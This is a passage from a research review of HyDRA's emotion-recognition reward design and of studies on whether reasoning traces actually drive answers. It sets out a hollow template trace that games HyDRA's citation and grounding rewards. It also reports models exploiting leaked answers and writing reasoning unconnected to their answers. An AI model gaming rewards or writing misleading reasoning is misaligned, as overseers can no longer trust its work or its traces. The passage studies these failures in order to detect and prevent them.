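A policy might earn the sufficiency reward by repeating the question in its trace, which would give the second model the question. Yu and colleagues also measured a stricter version of sufficiency that removes paraphrases of the question. That score rose too, so repetition does not explain all of the gain.

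These results count against both sides of the dispute over whether to reward reasoning. Leaving the trace unrewarded may preserve it as evidence for a monitor, but a trace that has no effect on the answer is poor evidence. A rule that checks whether the trace names hypotheses does not solve the problem, because a trace can name them whether or not it affects the answer. Either good examples or a reward for traces that affect the answer worked.

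HyDRA's cold start could have helped in the same way as o3-mini's solutions, although its examples came from a model that already had the labels, while Yu and colleagues asked o3-mini for steps that would lead a reader to the answer. Liu and colleagues did not measure either score. Their ablations show that training with two hypotheses and a citation reward is associated with better answers, but this could happen even if the hypotheses in a particular trace don't influence its answer.

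### Answers that precede the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early decisions in the internal activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as the models answered multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, to predict the final answer from a partial trace, and compared it with a monitor given only the text.

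On MMLU, which mainly tests recall, the probe could predict the models' final answers long before the monitor could. Even after the probe could predict an answer, the models went on writing as if they were still working it out. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the monitor improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

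Naming an emotion in a clip of a few seconds is probably closer to recall than to graduate-level science, which suggests that HyDRA could often decide early in its reasoning. But its small size suggests that it may decide later. In a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Boppana and colleagues also found that passages in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large change in the model's expected answer. This is a reason to take such passages seriously, although the researchers could not consistently establish that the passage and the change happened at the same moment. It is also uncertain whether the finding would hold for HyDRA, because DeepSeek-R1 learned to backtrack without a reward for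 doing so, while HyDRA is rewarded for making a comparison even if the model was never uncertain.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could predict whether a model would call an outside tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. They then pushed the model's internal activations towards the opposite choice, which reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning trace often justified the new choice. If HyDRA works the same way, it could write an equally tidy comparison supporting whichever emotion it had already chosen.

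### Changing the reasoning or the evidence

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, intervened on the text. They began a model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for an answer it would not otherwise have given, then let it continue. They counted a model as faithful on a question if two conditions held:

- The reasoning and the answer agreed, or the model explained why it had changed its mind. This had to hold both with and without the inserted argument.
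- The inserted argument changed the conclusion of the model's later reasoning or its answer.

Across 12 open models and 7,186 questions, 49.7% of the evaluated cases failed. The most common failure was inconsistency after the inserted argument. Some models accepted the flawed argument in their reasoning and then gave a different answer without comment, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. Some of the behaviour counted as failure seems reasonable. A model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original conclusion fails the second condition, because neither the conclusion of its reasoning nor its answer has changed.

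Faithfulness scores fell when reinforcement learning followed supervised training, from 60.1% to 46.3% for the MiMo-7B family of models and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suspect the drop came from the rewards, which were mostly for format and correct answers. But MiMo-7B scored 58.7% after reinforcement learning without the supervised stage, close to the original model's 59.3%, so reinforcement learning does not always lower faithfulness.

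They also scored traces from four models related to DeepSeek-R1, using an existing rule that rewards visible reasoning steps. Outputs whose reasoning and answer fitted together averaged 0.63, while those with an unexplained break between the two averaged 0.67, so the rule did not favor coherent outputs. The rule did not check for hypotheses, but HyDRA's citation term likewise does not depend on whether the answer follows from the comparison.

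In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) changed the evidence after a model had reasoned from it, but kept the reasoning. In one example, they edited a passage to give the comedian Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace and had a model reason from it. They then restored the original passage and asked for the answer. When models continued from their own reasoning, as HyDRA does, they repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of such conflicts. They followed the current evidence far more often when they received the same reasoning as ordinary text in a new request, followed by the evidence.

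These experiments show that deleting a trace is not enough to reveal its role, because a model can benefit equally from its reasoning in two settings but defer to it in only one. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of questions, having the trace raised accuracy by 4.7 points both when the model continued its own reasoning and when the trace was supplied in a new request. But when the trace conflicted with the evidence, the model followed the evidence 24.0% of the time in the first setting and 78.0% in the second.

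Li and colleagues also found that most of a trace's value lay in its last line. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only that line gave accuracy within 2.0 points of that achieved with the full trace. When they replaced the correct answer inside the trace with a wrong one, 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the models still had all the evidence.

This exposes a gap in the causal-importance score. If a model copies its answer from the last line of the trace, cutting that line will change the answer and make the trace seem important, even though the earlier comparison may have contributed nothing. HyDRA runs this risk because the prompt for its cold-start examples required the decision section to end with a set phrase naming the emotional state, and the answer block comes immediately after it.

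### Tests for a cited hypothesis

A suitable test would be to edit the hypotheses in a reasoning trace and check whether the answer changes. HyDRA's developers report no such test. In their ablations, they retrained the model rather than editing finished traces. The process measures that Salimi and colleagues used for CEDAR-GRPO count behaviours such as ruling out a rival hypothesis, but do not show whether the answer depended on them.

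*AbductionBench* (2026) also compares traces without changing them. Successful traces kept the correct explanation under consideration more than failed ones did (0.36 against 0.16) and compared candidates somewhat more thoroughly (0.62 against 0.52). These results are consistent with the idea that weighing hypotheses helps, but they are correlational. The first measure also depends on knowing the correct answer, so it partly measures success itself.

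No published study seems to have deleted a rejected hypothesis from a model's reasoning. The closest studies change the case itself or replay an investigation. *CDEG* (2026) adds one finding to a patient's record and asks a model which of two diagnoses the record now supports better. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) replays 43 scientific investigations by AI agents up to the point of diagnosis. Some versions include a working hypothesis that the model must defend or update. The agents had usually encountered evidence that could distinguish between the explanations, but they often failed to act on it.

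HyDRA's format would make a direct test fairly easy, because a program can find each hypothesis and its evidence in the JSON. The tester would keep the clip fixed, edit the hypotheses block, delete everything after it and let the model write a new comparison and answer. If the old decision section stayed in place, the model could copy the emotion from it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also changes a step and regenerates what follows.

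The tester would also need a placebo edit, and many samples per edit to separate its effect from chance. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses an edit that preserves the meaning as its placebo. If rewording H1 changes HyDRA's answer as often as deleting it does, the effect of the deletion can't be attributed to the loss of the hypothesis.

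The tester can **delete the rejected hypothesis**, removing sadness from the list and leaving pride mixed with disappointment. If the answer changes more often than under the placebo, the rejected hypothesis had some influence. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored sadness, or it may have weighed sadness properly and rejected it, in which case removing it should not affect the choice. The tester can then delete the chosen hypothesis instead. If the answer still doesn't change, it probably does not depend on the list.

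One test swaps the evidence between the hypotheses, so that the tears and shaking voice appear under pride and the raised medal and smile appear under sadness. A model that relies on the listed evidence should become less likely to choose pride, or should point out that the evidence no longer fits. If it chooses pride as often as before and writes a fluent comparison that doesn't mention the mismatch, the listed evidence isn't influencing its choice. A second version should move each hypothesis together with its evidence, so that H1 becomes H2. The model should still choose the same emotion, and if it doesn't, it is responding to labels or position.

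Such edits need checking before anyone relies on them. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) changed one decisive claim in the evidence for each question, then checked whether the reasoning and answer could change with it. Only 71.0% of the cases passed. Emotional evidence is probably harder to edit, since tears can be evidence of pride as well as sadness.

The tester replaces the chosen hypothesis, pride mixed with disappointment, with relief that a struggle has ended. If HyDRA's answer changes to "relieved", the hypothesis influenced the answer, though perhaps only because the model copies what it has written. If the answer stays the same and the reasoning notes that the girl does not look relieved, the model has checked the hypothesis against the clip. If the reasoning supports relief but the answer is still "proud, disappointed", the written decision did not determine the answer.

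No single result would be conclusive, because a model that copies any hypothesis it finds would look highly faithful in the third test. HyDRA's supporters would need to show that the answer changes to match a replacement hypothesis that fits the clip, doesn't change to match one that doesn't fit, and changes when the evidence favors a different hypothesis.

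## Can a model earn the reward without weighing the hypotheses?

HyDRA publishes its reward formulas, so anyone can check whether a trace would score well even if it compared nothing. In reward hacking, a model raises its score by exploiting a gap between what a reward measures and what its designers wanted. HyDRA's designers wanted the model to compare explanations, but several of their formulas measure only the words that usually accompany a comparison.

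### A hollow trace that outscores a careful one

Four of the ten points in HyDRA's reward depend only on the model's own text, and a short template could earn all four on any clip. The model would write under "Common" that H1 and H2 both fit one observation, under "Differences" that H2 fits better than H1, and under "Decision" that H2 is the best explanation. The template gives no reason for preferring H2, and the rules don't require one.

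Suppose the model uses this template for the girl on the podium. It proposes sadness as H1 and pride mixed with disappointment as H2, cites "tears in her eyes" as evidence for both, and answers "proud, sad". The careful trace scored earlier gave the same answer but also discussed her voice, the raised medal, her smile and her glance at the winner.

| Term | Careful trace | Hollow trace |
|---|---|---|
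| Accuracy | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Format | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three blocks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hypothesis citation | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Evidence consistency | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Semantic grounding | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Total | 7.62 | 9.20 |

Most of the points the careful trace loses are for using more evidence. Even a perfect answer would raise its total only to 8.42, so if both traces appeared in one group, the update would favour the hollow one.

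Because evidence consistency is scored as a share, one safe citation does as well as ten. The matching rule is also loose, so the single word "eyes" in square brackets would pass. The cold-start prompt puts headings and hypothesis labels in square brackets too, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether the program ignores these. If it counts them as failed citations, a model using the template would need more citations of evidence to make up for them.

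HyDRA's supporters can point to the semantic grounding term, which compares the declared evidence with cues that people have checked. Evidence consistency alone accepts anything the model declared earlier, so a model could invent trembling hands in the hypotheses block and cite them later. With grounding, a model that invents one of its four observations loses half a point if the invention resembles no human-checked cue.

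But the grounding score is also an average over what the model declares. If a clip has ten human-checked cues, a model that mentions only the most obvious one can still get full marks. This is a serious gap, because Liu and colleagues built HyDRA to stop models from settling on one striking cue and ignoring the rest. In CEDAR-GRPO, the judge lists the details, so a model loses credit for those it leaves out. HyDRA's developers could similarly reward the share of human-checked cues that a trace mentions, although this would also reward listing cues that have nothing to do with the emotion.

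No published evidence shows that HyDRA learned to write hollow traces. Training can reinforce a hollow trace only if the model writes one. HyDRA's cold-start examples contain full comparisons, and the penalty for diverging from the reference model discourages large changes in style. If HyDRA had drifted toward hollow traces, its traces would have contained fewer observations and citations as training went on, but Liu and colleagues do not report those counts.

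### Naming too few emotions

The accuracy term includes a length factor, the number of human labels divided by the number of predicted words, to discourage long lists of emotions. This factor exceeds 1 when the model names fewer emotions than the annotators did. The paper states that every reward lies between 0 and 1 but doesn't explain how the developers keep this term in that range.

The table shows the possible scores for a clip with six human labels when every word in the answer is right. In this simplified example, each label belongs to a different group on the emotion wheels.

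| Words in the answer | F1 | Length factor | Score as printed | Score with the factor capped at 1 | Score with the product capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 6 | 1.71 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

As printed, the formula gives a one-word answer the highest score and a complete answer the lowest. Capping the factor reverses this, while capping the product gives all four answers the same score.

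HyDRA's answers mostly contain two emotion words, while the human labels typically number five to eight. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that the model does not inflate its score by over-labelling. They add that a few precise words can cover the main emotions because the wheels merge related labels. The figures are strong evidence against over-labelling, but we would also expect them if the reward encouraged the model to leave emotions out.

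The clustering at two is weak evidence of which version the developers used. With a cap on the factor, naming more emotions would usually have raised the score, so longer answers should have become common. A cap on the product fits better. If each word has an independent 70% chance of being right, the expected score under that cap is 0.70 for one word, 0.81 for two and 0.82 for three, so a second word helps protect against a mistake but a third adds almost nothing.

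This matters for a method meant to recognise mixed feelings. A model could learn to name only "proud" and "sad" for the girl on the podium, and to leave out "relieved" because adding it is too risky. The developers could settle this by reporting how they limited the score and how many emotions the model named before reinforcement learning.

### Extra rewards that leave the best output unchanged

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, restate the theorem of Ng and colleagues that one kind of extra reward never changes which behaviour is best, and apply it to reasoning steps. A designer first assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, here the prompt plus the text written so far. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is

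$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where γ determines how much later rewards count. The potential of a finished output is 0.

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential Φ is the number of hypotheses the trace has named so far. Naming H1 adds 1 point, naming H2 adds another, and finishing the output subtracts 2. The total is 0, the same as for a trace that names no hypotheses. For any potential, the extra rewards add up to −Φ evaluated on the prompt alone, which is the same for every output, so they cannot change how the outputs rank.

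HyDRA calculates its citation bonus from the finished text and never subtracts it later. The bonus can therefore give the less accurate of two outputs the higher total reward if their accuracy scores differ by less than 0.25. If the model can cite without losing accuracy, the output with the highest reward both cites and is accurate. The bonus causes harm when citation and accuracy conflict, or when the model learns the easier of the two first.

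The theorem also implies that potential-based rewards cannot make naming hypotheses worthwhile for its own sake, though they can help a model find good outputs sooner. If a developer added them to the total for each output, as HyDRA does with its rewards, they would have no effect under GRPO, because they would add the same constant to every output in a group and subtracting the group's mean would cancel it. The developer would have to apply them to individual steps instead.

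Sun and colleagues' GRPO-R uses a potential that depends on a measure of how deeply the model reasons at each step. They convert the activations of several late layers into next-token predictions and measure how far these differ from the final layer's prediction. They take a large difference to mean that the model is still working something out, and a small one to mean that it is matching a familiar pattern. Very high scores earn nothing, because they tend to accompany steps in which a model wrongly revises correct work. A model cannot raise this measure just by inserting a phrase that a rule looks for.

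In tests of two 1.5-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks, GRPO-R beat ordinary GRPO in eight of ten comparisons, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. Most of the gains were small. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one model solved one more problem with GRPO-R than with GRPO, and the other solved three more. In practice, GRPO-R departs from the theorem because it subtracts the same average from the reward for every step, so an output's total depends partly on how many steps it has.

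### Choosing rewards that are harder to fake

Salimi and colleagues considered this risk before they chose CEDAR-GRPO's rewards. They rated several measures of reasoning on whether each would help with the training problems and how easily a model could raise it through style, length or formatting. They decided against rewarding self-correction and expressions of uncertainty, because a model could write a false start just to correct it, or add "perhaps" to every sentence. Leaving these measures out of the reward also made them more useful for evaluating the trained model.

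The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement. They describe no experiment in which they trained a model on a rejected measure or tried to fake the ones they kept. Coverage may be easier to fake than they suggest. The judge checks whether a trace connects its hypothesis to each detail, so a model could earn credit for invented connections, like the one involving the tall buildings in the example of the man at the fountain.

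By the same standard, HyDRA's citation term is a poor choice because a model can raise it just by adding "H1" and "H2" in the right places.

### Models that gamed rewards for reasoning

Researchers have documented several cases of models scoring well without doing what the scorer's designers intended. For example, Kim and Yang saw models write well-structured but irrelevant arguments, and Zhang and colleagues found search agents citing evidence about unrelated people.

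Jamwal and Bhat (2026), in *Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models*, report a similar problem in a Stanford student project. They trained a model of HyDRA's size to reason by asking and answering its own questions. A judge model scored each question for relevance and each answer for quality, and the reward included the average of these scores. In an early version that gave the judge's scores too much weight, the model wrote wordy question-and-answer pairs with little content. They mention this among the difficulties they met and give no figures, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

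A model can also game an answer reward while writing a plausible trace. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained a model on mathematics problems that contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The model learned to use the leaked answer while writing what could look like an ordinary solution. It scored 67.9% when the leak was present but 5.7% on a test of whether it could solve the problems without relying on the leak. A model trained without the leak scored 48.4%. The result shows that someone who reads only the reasoning can miss reward hacking. It does not show what a citation bonus would do, because the reward in this experiment did not depend on the trace.

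### Making correct answers count for more

One remedy is to prevent good-looking reasoning from making up for a wrong answer. C-GRPO does this by rewarding citations only when the answer is right. Jamwal and Bhat use a softer rule, limiting the judge's weight so that any right answer scores higher than any wrong one.

The system gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required format, and penalties can subtract up to 0.2. A correct, well-formatted output therefore earns at least 0.9 before the judge's score is added, and a wrong one earns at most 0.1. The judge's score ranges from −1 to 1 and is multiplied by λ. In the worst case, it lowers the correct output's total to 0.9 − λ and raises the wrong one's to 0.1 + λ, so the correct output still scores higher as long as λ is below 0.4.

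HyDRA's weights do not meet this standard, because a wrong answer can earn 6 points and accuracy is worth only 4. To guarantee that a right answer outscores a wrong one, the developers would have to cut the other weights by more than a third. Even then, a half-right answer could score lower than a completely wrong one, because HyDRA's accuracy score has many levels between right and wrong.

The effect of a small weight also depends on the training method. Jamwal and Bhat used RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all four sampled answers are wrong and two of them earn a bonus of 0.1. GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1, while RLOO gives about +0.07 and −0.07, so a small bonus has only a small effect under RLOO.

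On Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy was 59.9% without the judge's score and between 60.1% and 62.3% with it. These figures come from 50 puzzles and one training run per version, so the difference may be due to chance. Jamwal and Bhat found no reward hacking once the limit was in place, but they do not report how many pairs were empty or padded.

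When HyDRA's hollow trace reaches the right answer, a gate would still give it the full reward, and a limit on the weights would still let it outscore a careful trace with the same answer.

### Penalties for padding and checks against outside records

Developers can also penalise padding directly. Jamwal and Bhat subtract points when a trace contains more than five pairs or breaks the format. This discourages the wordiness they saw earlier. It would not help against the hollow trace, which scores well because it leaves evidence out, and a length penalty could make that problem worse.

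An outside record is harder to satisfy with empty text. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, another Stanford student project from 2026, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give real references when answering medical questions. A program looked up each reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two databases of scholarly publications. The reward was

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{real}} - 2N_{\text{fake}}}{N} - 0.1\,u$$

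where N is the number of references and u is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references earned −1. At the best point in training, the share of fabricated references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%. A model cannot pass this check by inventing a reference and repeating it, as it could with HyDRA's evidence-consistency rule.

However, this formula has the same weakness as HyDRA's evidence terms, because it averages only over what the model cites. If every sentence has a citation, one real reference scores as well as ten. Before training, outputs with a positive reward contained 2.5 references on average, compared with 7.2 for all outputs. Goyal calls scoring well with few references an exploit and checked whether training reinforced it. At the best point in training, outputs with a positive reward contained 7.5 references on average, compared with 7.7 for all outputs.

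That comparison is weaker than it looks, because positive rewards were very rare. Only about three of 160 outputs earned one before training, and four at the best point. The results across the whole set are better evidence. The average number of references rose slightly, and the reward improved on 30 of the 40 test questions. Goyal also found no sign that the model was reusing references across questions or crowding several into one sentence.

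Other changes are harder to interpret. The share of references with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, fell from 54% to 14%. The model may have stopped inventing identifiers, but readers also had fewer links to follow. On one specialised question, the model began citing famous papers on other topics. The reward depended on whether a paper existed, so a real but irrelevant paper earned full credit.

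### Judges and audits

A judge model could detect that the hollow trace gives no reason for preferring H2, and developers could withhold the citation points unless the trace states one. But judges can miss reward hacking that leaves no clear sign in the text. Wang and colleagues found that a 72-billion-parameter model reading the traces detected hacking on logic questions with an F1 score of about 40 out of 100, and a smaller judge scored about 10 on programming problems.

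Their own method scored about 80 on both by using the model's internal calculations. For each trace, they compute how a small set of added parameters would have to change to make that trace more likely, and compress the result into a short vector. A program sorts the vectors into two groups, and a language model reads 16 traces from each group to decide which group contains the hacking.

Wang and colleagues then used this audit to repair the mathematics model. They stopped training before hacking became dominant, sampled new outputs, and kept those that had the right answer and seemed honest. Further training on these outputs raised the accuracy the model achieved without relying on the leak from 30.5% to 37.1%. Training on randomly chosen correct outputs raised it only to 32.0%, so most of the gain came from filtering for honesty. The method works less well once more than 90% of outputs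 involve hacking, because too few honest ones remain to form a clear group. It is also untested on rewards for reasoning, so it might not separate a hollow comparison of hypotheses from a real one.

HyDRA's developers could start with a simpler audit that tracks, during training, how many observations, citations and emotion words each trace contains and how often its two hypotheses differ only in wording. They could also look for sentences that recur across unrelated clips, since a model that had learned the template would keep writing that H2 fits better than H1. Measures that are not part of the reward would be the most useful, because training directly raises the ones that are.
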